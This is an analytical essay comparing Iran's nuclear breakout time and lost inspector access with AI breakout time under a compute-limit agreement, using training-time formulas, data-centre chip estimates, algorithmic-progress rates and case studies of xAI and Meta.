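Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while Trump threatens to attack its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It says it will resume full inspections once legal and practical conditions allow. On 16 November a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would stay out of the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions had been met. He suggested that requests for access might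 be a way to find out how well American weapons had worked. His argument is self-serving, but a government at war has a reason to keep damage reports from its enemy, whether or not it is also hiding uranium.

### Who says what about the remaining uranium

The 440.9 kg figure is the IAEA's estimate for 13 June 2025. The agency has been unable to check it since, although its guidelines call for monthly checks on material of this kind. News reports often say the stock is enough for ten bombs, while Goldston says nine. Dividing all the uranium-235 in the stock by 25 kg gives more than ten. Goldston's figure is lower because it allows for the uranium-235 that would remain in the tails after enrichment to 90 per cent.

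Most claims put the largest share of the enriched uranium at Isfahan. Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a significant amount was in the tunnels there. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he told its interviewer in July that the agency believed the uranium was still at Iran's nuclear facilities (*IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2026).

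The Institute for Science and International Security has also estimated how the stock is divided between sites. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports its estimates as 265 to 287 kg buried at Isfahan, up to 80 kg at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. No inspector has confirmed this breakdown. Ynet also reports that US intelligence agencies believe Iranians can still reach the Isfahan material through a narrow access point, although the site is under constant surveillance. Most of the uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so moving it would not require heavy vehicles.

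Iran does not claim that the strikes destroyed its stock of enriched uranium. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in March 2026 that he had offered to dilute it to a lower enrichment level. The International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) reports that by November Iranian officials were refusing to send it abroad, while Trump said there was no need for a nuclear deal. Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former adviser to the supreme leader, said that Iran still needed the uranium and might enrich to 90 per cent for propulsion systems, though this was not an official decision. Stephen N R's Gulf News report *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* finds no verified evidence that Iran has used the absence of inspectors to advance towards a bomb. On 19 November, Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers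 demand inspections* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had demanded that Iran restore inspectors' access.

These claims are mostly compatible, and much of the uranium is probably still where it was in June 2025. But the claims rest on satellite images, intelligence and inferences from the last inspections, none of which could show that a few dozen cylinders are still in place.

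### Material is not a weapon

The Algemeiner made a common mistake in its headline about a nuclear weapon in 12 days, because the estimate was for the uranium alone. After enrichment, Iran would have to turn the gas into metal, shape a core, assemble it with explosives and a detonator, and probably fit the device to a missile. The Arms Control Association cites former US officials who thought this would take about a year, and a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 that put the material six months away and the bomb about two years away.

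Defenders of the measure can reply that fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to make and the easiest to monitor. Iran could also do much of the weapon-building before or during enrichment. The IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003, and a 2011 IAEA report described work on detonators and on shaping uranium metal. If Iran had already prepared everything else, turning the material into a weapon might take closer to the IAEA's conversion time of one to three weeks than to a year.

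The reply justifies using material as an early warning, but breakout time still does not predict when Iran would have a bomb. The Association warned in 2020 that treating a bomb's worth of material as the point by which others must stop Iran could become a justification for military strikes, which might push Iran towards building a weapon. The first part looks reasonable after 2025. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that the second may be coming true, though there is no public evidence that Iran has decided to build a weapon.

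Critics also object that breakout time counts only one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* considers it very unlikely that a state would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and risk attack for a single untested weapon. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* estimated the time to five warheads, and concluded that Iran's known capacity at the time did not allow it to build an arsenal quickly. This objection was strong while Iran had only low-enriched uranium, but became much weaker once Iran had a stock enriched to 60 per cent. With that stock, the single cascade Goldston considered could produce enough uranium for five bombs in about four months, and four cascades could do it in one month.

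### Secret plants

A breakout estimate for declared sites also assumes that Iran would use them, but its record suggests it would not. Iran began building Natanz in secret, and an Iranian opposition group revealed the site in 2002. The United States, Britain and France exposed Fordow in 2009, while it was under construction. US intelligence agencies judged that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely use undeclared plants than declared ones. Using declared plants would be reckless because inspectors visit them regularly and foreign aircraft can destroy them.

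Other countries' programmes have also surprised outsiders. Heinonen mentions the Soviet centrifuge programme, which went undetected for years despite intensive intelligence work, as well as a Syrian reactor and an advanced North Korean centrifuge plant.

The deal's supporters had a good reply, because its inspections covered much more than Natanz and Fordow. The deal provided for monitoring of uranium mines and mills for 25 years and of centrifuge rotor production for 20, and it set up a special channel for buying sensitive equipment. To supply a secret plant, Iran would have had to hide an entire supply chain or divert material from one that inspectors were watching. The limits on Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium also helped, because a secret plant with only natural uranium would need about 5,000 IR-1s, or five or six IR-6 cascades, to produce enough for one bomb a year.

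That protection weakened as the stock became more enriched. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* points out that secret sites can now be smaller and easier to hide. With 49 kg of 60 per cent uranium, Iran would need only one cascade of 175 machines and less than a month. Goldston considers it credible that Iran already has one or more hidden cascades, because the IAEA had not monitored centrifuge manufacture for over four years before the strikes, but there is no public proof. A hidden cascade could be in the unvisited plant at Isfahan, in the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain near Natanz, or at a site nobody has named.

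### How precise the figure ever was

Published estimates of Iran's breakout time differed by a factor of nearly two even while inspectors had good access. For about 9,000 centrifuges in 2015, Heinonen estimated three months using the existing uranium stock, while the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives 1.6 months. Analysts have to make assumptions about how quickly Iran could rearrange its cascades, how many centrifuges would break and how much uranium it would waste. They also define a bomb's worth of material differently. Albright and Burkhard count 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, while the IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235, which takes about a tenth more weapon-grade uranium.

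Advanced centrifuges add to the uncertainty because they have a shorter public record. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* puts the output of the IR-2m and IR-4 at 3 to 5 SWU a year. A plant with only these machines would have a breakout time 40 per cent shorter at the top of that range than at the bottom. The IR-1 is better understood, and the United States reportedly has a test cascade of them. An estimate of "3.8 months" still looks more precise than the evidence allows, although Albright and Burkhard published a range with it.

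Negotiators could tolerate much of this error. If every IR-1 produced a fifth less than they assumed, breakout would take 25 per cent longer both before and after the deal, so the deal would still lengthen it by the same proportion. They could be fairly confident that the limits made breakout several times longer, even if "one year" was approximate. The error matters more to a government deciding whether it has time to respond. A government that needs nine months to agree on sanctions and apply them might manage if breakout takes a year, but not if it takes the seven or eight months that Heinonen estimated for the draft deal.

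### When the inventory is unknown

A wide range is still useful if analysts know what they are measuring. Before June 2025, they had an IAEA figure for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent and a count of the cascades at declared sites. Both are now guesses. If Iran has no working cascade and no safe access to its uranium, producing a bomb's worth could take many months or longer. If it has one hidden cascade and a few cylinders from Isfahan, it would need 25 days. The public evidence does not rule out either case, and an average of the two estimates would be meaningless.

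No one knows when to start counting breakout time, either. Inspectors would normally look for the first physical sign of a decision to proceed, such as missing cylinders or a change in a cascade's piping. Without access, they might find out only after Iran had completed the breakout. Satellites might detect digging at the Isfahan tunnels, but they would be much less likely to detect centrifuges running in an unmarked building.

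Partial access would not solve the problem either. One bomb needs 48.6 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, or 11 per cent of the 440.9 kg stock. Inspectors could find almost nine-tenths of the stock and still be unable to rule out a bomb's worth elsewhere. They would also have to work out how many centrifuges Iran had made since February 2021, perhaps from incomplete records. The strikes wrecked Iran's main enrichment plants and so probably lengthened its actual breakout time, but inspectors then lost access, which made that time impossible to estimate.

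An agreement on AI would face the same difficulty if inspectors lost track of the chips. A partly trained model would be even harder to account for than a cylinder of uranium, because its weights can be copied while the original stays in place.

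## A large declared cluster: from decision to trained model

A declared cluster of AI chips is an easier case than Iran's missing uranium, because an inspector can calculate the length of a training run from a short formula:

**training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × rated speed × utilisation)**

For a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) at 40 per cent utilisation, the calculation goes as follows:

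1. An H100's rated speed is 989 trillion operations a second, so 100,000 of them have a rated speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁹.
2. At 40 per cent utilisation, they do 3.96 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second.
3. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.53 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes ten times as long, about 290 days at 40 per cent utilisation. That rate is realistic for a competent team. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) for training on up to 16,384 H100s. The run would take about 560 days at the Beam team's 21 per cent and 210 days at the 56 per cent of *Deep Ignorance*.

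Clusters of about this size exist in several countries. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e, which would take 36 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP at the same utilisation. The run would probably take longer in practice. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the American think tank IFP, says the software for Huawei's chips is prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters.

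The rated speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. The 989 trillion is for 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, an H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says major AI laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats for training. If a team could do the whole run in 8-bit at the same utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP would take 15 days. Nvidia's newer B300 chip is about three times faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones, though in December 2025 IFP knew of no frontier company that used 4-bit to train large models. Since the number of operations is the same in every format, a cap on total FLOP allows the same run in any of them, but using fewer bits could shrink the time available to detect it by half or more.

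### From one site to a national stock

The largest known AI data centre in late November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.475 million H100e. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The figure comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. In August, the institute's *Colossus 2* (2026) put the site at 1.11 million. Two years earlier the largest known data centre had 100,000, the size of the cluster in the example, and Epoch AI finds that the record has since doubled every seven months.

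A government could also pool the chips of several companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the five companies owned the same share of the running chips, they had about 11.4 million H100e in operation.

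*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) gives the most detailed public estimate of a national project. It assumes that the US government pools private chips and spends about $244 billion a year on chips, the same share of national income as it spent on NASA at the peak of the Apollo programme. Based on chip prices, a 100-day run could reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Nvidia's sales trend gives 27 million H100e and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The headline estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the training run of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

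The table applies the formula to each stock, with 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation.

| Stock | H100e | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.475 million | 2 days | 20 days | 200 days |
| Five largest US owners, end of 2025 | 11.4 million | 6 hours | 2.6 days | 26 days |
| Berg and Ho's project, end of 2027 | 27 million | 2.6 hours | 26 hours | 11 days |

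On these assumptions, Berg and Ho's 27 million H100e would do about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. Using 8-bit numbers would double this to 1.8 × 10²⁹, close to their headline figure.

Berg and Ho's forecast of the stock may turn out too low. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, so manufacturers sold about 13 million H100e that year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued throughout 2026, manufacturers would sell about 33 million more, bringing the total to more than 50 million by the end of the year. If the five companies kept their share, they would then own over 27 million. Berg and Ho projected that the whole project would have that many a year later, although some of the companies' chips are outside the United States.

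These times are hard to compare with actual training runs because companies rarely publish how much compute they used. *Power & grid demand*, which reproduces Epoch AI's estimates, lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI finds that training runs at the frontier have grown about fivefold a year. Extending that trend from Grok 4 gives roughly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, which Colossus 2 could complete in a little over three months. Nobody outside the companies can confirm that anyone has done a run of this size, but the frontier could easily have passed a danger line of 10²⁷ FLOP already.

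### Why more chips stop helping

Nobody could train a frontier model in the 2.6 hours the formula gives. Training proceeds in steps, each of which corrects the weights using one batch of text. Extra chips can share the work within a step, but they cannot start step 1,000 before step 999 has finished. The minimum training time is therefore the number of steps multiplied by the shortest possible time per step. If a run needed 500,000 steps and each took at least two seconds, it would last at least eleven and a half days, however many chips it used.

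Larger batches reduce the number of steps, up to a point. A bigger batch gives a more accurate correction, but once the correction is fairly accurate, more text adds little. McCandlish and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found that the trade-off roughly follows

**(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1**

where S is the number of steps and E the amount of data the model processes. S_min is the fewest steps that could ever be enough, and E_min is the least data. A developer who accepts twice the minimum number of steps must process twice the minimum data. Cutting the steps to 1.25 times the minimum takes five times the minimum data, and cutting them to 1.1 times takes eleven. Since FLOP rise in proportion to data, an actor in a hurry can pay for speed with chips, but the price soon becomes absurd. If the danger line is a FLOP total, the hurried run also crosses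 it with a weaker model.

**Communication.** The chips have to exchange results during every step. When more chips share a batch, each has less arithmetic to do, but the time spent exchanging results does not fall as quickly, so utilisation drops. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models this effect and finds that, for a three-month run, utilisation begins to fall significantly above about 10²⁸ FLOP and runs above about 10³¹ FLOP are infeasible. Larger batches or differently shaped models could raise both limits. A shorter run would reach them at a lower total FLOP because it has less time for its steps. The breakout formula is therefore reasonable for a 10²⁷ FLOP run on Colossus 2 but much too optimistic for the same run on a pooled national stock.

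**Hardware failures.** Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have an interruption every half hour. Colossus 2, with roughly 580,000 physical chips equivalent to about 2.5 H100e each, would have one every five minutes.

Developers limit the damage by regularly saving a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and going back to it after a failure. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work. With the best interval, which John Young derived in 1974, the share of time lost is roughly

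**√(2 × time to save ÷ time between failures)**

If each save stops the run for 30 seconds, the run loses about 7 per cent of its time with a failure every three hours, 18 per cent with one every half hour and 44 per cent with one every five minutes. Restarting the machines adds to the loss. But a team that can save a copy in one second, for example in the memory of neighbouring machines, would lose only about 8 per cent even with a failure every five minutes. Meta kept its cluster training productively over 90 per cent of the time. The time lost to failures therefore depends mostly on the team's engineering, and failures slow an inexperienced owner far more than an experienced one.

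**Power at one site.** Berg and Ho estimate that their 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption. They argue that the government could supply it by taking over gas-fired plants already planned for 2027 and using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders first. The estimate looks low. Colossus 2's computing equipment needs 1,246 megawatts, or about 845 watts per H100e, and at that rate 27 million H100e would need nearly 23 gigawatts. Chips that arrive in 2027 should use less power for the same work, which would close part of the gap. The 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts in total. The largest site under construction should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

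A pooled stock would therefore be spread over dozens of places for the next few years. Developers are working on training across several buildings and campuses for commercial reasons, and *Data Centers 2026*, a newsletter article on the largest sites, describes this as a growing focus. Links between campuses are slower than links inside a building, so the communication limit is tighter. A country would more likely do the main run at one or two of its biggest sites and use the rest for experiments, generating training data, and the later stages of training.

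### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only the main training run, and the work before and after it adds to the breakout time.

First the owner has to free the chips. Epoch AI notes that a data centre may be running many jobs at once for different users. SpaceXAI, for example, shares Colossus 2 with the AI developer Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. The owner would have to stop those jobs, copy the training data to the site, and test the network before starting. Developers do not publish how long this takes. A few days seems plausible where one company runs all the software, and longer where customers have contracts and their own computers to move. Epoch AI also notes that when Microsoft or Amazon runs another developer's model for its own customers, the developer may have no power to reassign those chips to research, though a government with emergency powers could order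 the reassignment.

A sudden withdrawal of chips from paying customers would also be hard to hide. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the older Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, and it would certainly notice if it lost access. But a developer could start with the chips it uses for its own research and training. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on that work, so a company in that position could redirect a large stock without interrupting any service.

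Developers next do trial runs, testing new methods and settings on smaller models before committing a whole cluster, because a fault that appears only at full size can waste weeks. Berg and Ho consider these "derisking runs" a serious limit on their project, and suggest they partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer than OpenAI expected. Developers need more of them for bigger jumps in scale, so an owner repeating a run of last year's size could skip most of them.

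A long stage of reinforcement learning usually follows the main run. The model attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing software, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This stage was once a small addition, but xAI said that for Grok 4 it had done reinforcement learning on the scale of the initial training. Utilisation is generally lower than in the main run, because the model writes its attempts one token at a time and chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. A single attempt at a long programming task can take hours, and adding chips does not shorten it. But separate attempts need little communication with each other, so this stage suits a stock of chips scattered over many sites.

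Testing comes last. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, spending much of the time between on safety work. An actor in a hurry would cut most of that work but would still want to test whether the model could do what it was built for.

These stages matter most for the largest clusters. As a rough illustration, suppose an experienced developer in a hurry spends five days freeing the chips, three weeks on trial runs and ten days on testing. Suppose also that reinforcement learning takes as many FLOP as the main run, at half the utilisation.

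| Stage, for a main run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 H100e | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeing chips, trial runs and testing | 36 days | 36 days |
| Main run | 29 days | 2 days |
| Reinforcement learning | 59 days | 4 days |
| Total | 124 days | 42 days |

Colossus 2 has almost 15 times as many chips but produces a trained model only three times faster, because most of its 42 days are spent on work that more chips would not speed up much. With a main run of 10²⁷ FLOP, its total rises to about 96 days. If other states needed four months to respond, as in the earlier example of a twelve-month breakout, even immediate detection would be too late for both the 42-day and the 96-day totals.

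A careful owner could also finish trial runs on small models before making any decision that an inspector would recognise, because such runs look like ordinary research and might well be permitted. That would cut the 42 days to 21. The IAEA's conversion times also allow for preparation done in advance.

The total also depends on how the danger line is defined. An actor crosses a FLOP limit partway through training, perhaps weeks before it has a useful model. It crosses a capability limit only when the model can do the dangerous thing, which may happen late in reinforcement learning or not at all.

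Chips still in crates add another delay. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months between delivery and paid use, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks, according to Epoch AI.

### The FLOP needed for a given ability keep falling

Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 SWU however good the centrifuges are, but the FLOP needed to train a model with a given ability fall as data and algorithms improve. A FLOP limit that identified dangerous models fairly well when negotiators agreed on it will therefore gradually become too high to identify them.

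A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could stop GPT-4.5 but allow GPT-5, the stronger model on most tests. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. *Power & grid demand* puts its training compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a sixth of GPT-4.5's total. Both figures are outside estimates, and OpenAI put much of its effort into reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not measure the rate of progress.

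The usual estimate of the rate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They compared language models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted text, and found that the computing needed to reach a given level halved about every eight months. The uncertainty was large, from five months to fourteen. If the trend continues, the time for a run on a fixed stock is

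**time after t months = time now ÷ 2^(t / h)**

where h is the halving time in months. The table applies this to the 290-day run, on the same 100,000 H100e and with the same ability as the target.

| Halving time | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 290 days | 160 days | 90 days |
| 8 months | 290 days | 100 days | 37 days |
| 5 months | 290 days | 55 days | 11 days |

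With the middle estimate, a stock that gave others most of a year's warning gives them about five weeks two years later, even with no added chips. To keep the warning time constant, an agreement would have to cut the permitted stock by almost two-thirds every year. Lowering the FLOP limit at the same rate, from 10²⁷ to about 3.5 × 10²⁶ after a year and 1.25 × 10²⁶ after two, would keep the limit tied to the same ability but would not restore the lost warning time.

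If chips are not limited either, the two trends multiply. The largest site grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the work needed to reach a given ability falls 2.8-fold a year by the middle estimate, so the time the largest site needs to do that work falls about ninefold a year.

Two later studies conflict with the eight-month figure, in opposite directions. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold improvement that earlier work implied between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations on small models, these accounted for less than a tenfold improvement, and they thought others in the literature added less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with the size of the run.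 This weakens the case for a steady trend, because much of the past gain came from a single change that developers cannot make again. The remaining innovations suggest slower progress, at least for small runs. An actor with a large cluster may also gain more from a new method than an actor with a small one.

A December 2025 essay by Aaron Scher, one of the researchers behind the agenda that defined AI breakout time, argues for a much faster rate. It is titled *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*. Catch-up progress is the fall in the computing needed to match an ability that some model already has. It is the relevant measure for breakout if the danger line is an ability that a leading company reached some time ago. But developers who are catching up can learn from the leaders' published methods and train on outputs from the leaders' models, so a high catch-up rate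 partly reflects outside help. An actor cut off from that help should expect a lower rate.

A sixty-fold gain each year is also hard to believe as a lasting trend. Over two years it would cut the compute needed for a 10²⁷ FLOP run to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, only ten times the compute of the five-day run on 128 chips in *Deep Ignorance*. The range from five to fourteen months is more defensible for planning, though a short burst of faster progress would leave almost no time to renegotiate a limit.

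Falling requirements also make very long breakout times misleading. The formula gives eight years for 10²⁸ FLOP on 100,000 H100e. But if the work halves every eight months and the owner can use the new methods, it can finish in about three years by waiting about two, until the same ability takes 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and then training for just under a year. In general, waiting leads to an earlier finish whenever the run would last longer than h ÷ ln 2, or about eleven and a half months when h is eight. *The Longest Training Run* (Sevilla et al., 2022) makes a similar argument about commercial developers. An agreement that seems to guarantee eight years of safety therefore guarantees about three, and there would be no training run to detect during the first two.

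The price of using a model is separate from the cost of training one, and has fallen much faster. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Smaller models, better software for serving them, cheaper chips and competition between sellers all contribute. Using these rates in the training formula would wrongly shorten 290 days to a month or a few hours.

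Efficiency in running models still has some effect on breakout time. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of its chips had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity therefore did about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model, so a similar gain there would shorten it from 59 days to about 33 in the example, while the main run would still take 29 days.

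## xAI and Meta: many chips, and what else a frontier model needed

On the rough figures above, an experienced developer could use Colossus 2 to produce a frontier model in about six weeks, but an owner with the same chips and no experience would take far longer. The best public evidence of how much longer comes from xAI and Meta, which both had plenty of chips while lacking other things a frontier model needed. xAI took about 19 months from its public launch to its first model near the frontier. Meta took about 16 months from announcing a new laboratory to releasing a model it could plausibly call a frontier model.

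### xAI, 2023 to 2026

Elon Musk launched xAI in March 2023 with 12 co-founders, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again*, and announced it that July. Most of the founders had worked at Google, DeepMind, OpenAI or Microsoft, so the company had experienced people before it had many chips. It trained its early models on small clusters. Epoch AI says Grok 2 used 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle, while R&D World puts the number at 8,000.

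xAI turned an abandoned factory in Memphis into Colossus. Fortune (2024) reported that the cluster started up over the first weekend of September 2024 with 100,000 H100s, more than any other single AI cluster. Grok 3 followed in February 2025 and topped Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes.

xAI did not keep that position. Colossus was still the largest fully operational single cluster in September 2025, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025). Six months later Musk admitted that Grok was behind Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, and the company hoped to close the gap by mid-2026 (The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*). SpaceX had bought xAI the month before. Nine of the 11 co-founders other than Musk had left since 2024, as had about a dozen senior engineers, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits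 xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*.

The company then partly caught up. Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in coding, according to 量子位's *马斯克Grok重回牌桌！新模型性能追平Opus更快还更省，Token直接砍到1/4* (2026). In September Musk rated Grok 4.7 about level with Opus 5.0. By 10 November Anthropic had moved on to Opus 5.5, and Musk conceded that the unreleased Grok 4.8 would not be as good. He predicted that Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5 within months (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026)). So xAI is somewhat behind the leaders almost two years after first drawing level with them, with about five times as many chips.

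### Meta, 2024 to 2026

Meta had experience training large models. In July 2024 it released Llama 3 405B, trained with about twice as many FLOP as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned roughly 830,000 H100e by the end of that year. By then it had also built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models.

Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and disappointed. Fortune (2026) recounts that some critics accused Meta of training it on the questions in public tests, and that a former Meta AI executive denied this. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes a "middling reaction" to the Llama family from users and in independent rankings. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 4, Behemoth, on 32,000 H100s and never released it.

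In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the new laboratory. The technical overhaul began around August. *Life After Llama* reports that the laboratory's first product, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026 and placed fourth on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

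Muse Wonder followed on 12 October 2026. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes it as a frontier model, and Meta's own tests put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in some areas, including coding. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the outside testing firm Vals ranked it first on cybersecurity tasks and near the top on several other tests. Artificial Analysis praised a "material jump" over Meta's previous models, which is a weaker claim than parity with the leading models.

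### Similar stocks, different results

A shortage of chips does not explain Llama 4. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computing capacity available to each developer, in H100e. For Google and Meta, the estimates cover only their AI laboratories.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million |
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million |
| Meta | 248,000 | 996,000 |
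| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million |
| xAI | 203,000 | 635,000 |

At the end of 2024, Meta, Anthropic and xAI had similar stocks of chips for frontier AI. The estimate for Meta ranges widely, from 124,000 to 480,000, because nobody outside the company knows how it divides its chips between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. But even the low figure is nearly four times what Meta used for Behemoth. Within a few months xAI had a frontier model, while Meta had Llama 4, which was not at the frontier.

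The figures for xAI in 2026 are harder to interpret. Anthropic started the year with almost twice as much computing capacity as xAI, which may account for some of its lead. But besides renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic, SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October for $920 million a month. This suggests that a lack of chips was not SpaceX's main problem, although it may simply have wanted the money.

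### People, methods and data

Meta started the overhaul about two months after announcing its laboratory, but it paid unusually large sums to hire so quickly. An owner with less money or a worse reputation might need six months to assemble a comparable team.

A company can also lose key staff. xAI paused Macrohard, its project to build an agent that could do any office job, when the project's leader left a few weeks after taking over. Musk publicly apologised to people xAI had turned down and said he was going back through old applications. The chips remain when people leave, so a stock can look as threatening as before while its owner becomes less able to use it.

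Experienced staff bring unpublished methods with them, and good methods can help more than a large purchase of chips. By Meta's own account, Muse Spark matched Llama 4 Maverick, released a year earlier, with less than a tenth of the training compute. If so, the new methods were worth as much as a tenfold increase in chips. Ho and colleagues' middle estimate for the whole field is an efficiency gain of only 2.8-fold a year, so Meta was probably catching up on techniques that its rivals already used. Maverick may also have been unusually inefficient, which would make the improvement look larger.

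Meta spent nine months rebuilding its methods and software before Muse Spark. Another owner may need less time if it copies from the leaders, or more if it starts with no experience. Chips still mattered after Meta improved its methods. When Meta compared models with similar scores on the kinds of task it had trained them for, Muse Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than the smaller Muse Spark 1.3. Meta attributes this to the larger base model.

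A frontier model also needs data, especially for reinforcement learning, in which it practises on simulated tasks called "environments". Ordinary web text does not supply these. Both companies paid heavily for help with this. Meta bought its stake in Scale AI, while xAI trained Grok 4.5 partly on data from Cursor's coding assistant, and SpaceX later bought Cursor outright. According to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), the model was in private testing about a month after Musk first disclosed its base model. xAI could therefore use the data quickly, but Cursor had needed many programmers as customers to collect it. A chip owner with no such company to buy might need three to six months to build enough environments, though that range is a guess because developers do not publish how long the work takes.

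### Experiments before the final run

Most R&D compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much three companies spent on the final runs of released models. They estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million of its $5 billion R&D compute budget on these runs in 2024. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026, and Denain and Wu calculated the cost of their final runs from estimated FLOP, utilisation and rental prices.

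Spending on rented chips is roughly proportional to chip-hours, so dividing the length of the final run by its share of that spending gives the time the same stock would need for the whole research programme. The table gives this time for the main runs in the earlier examples, at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Company | Final runs as share of research computing | 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100e | 10²⁷ FLOP on Colossus 2 |
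|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | 300 days | 210 days |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 240 days | 160 days |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 130 days | 90 days |

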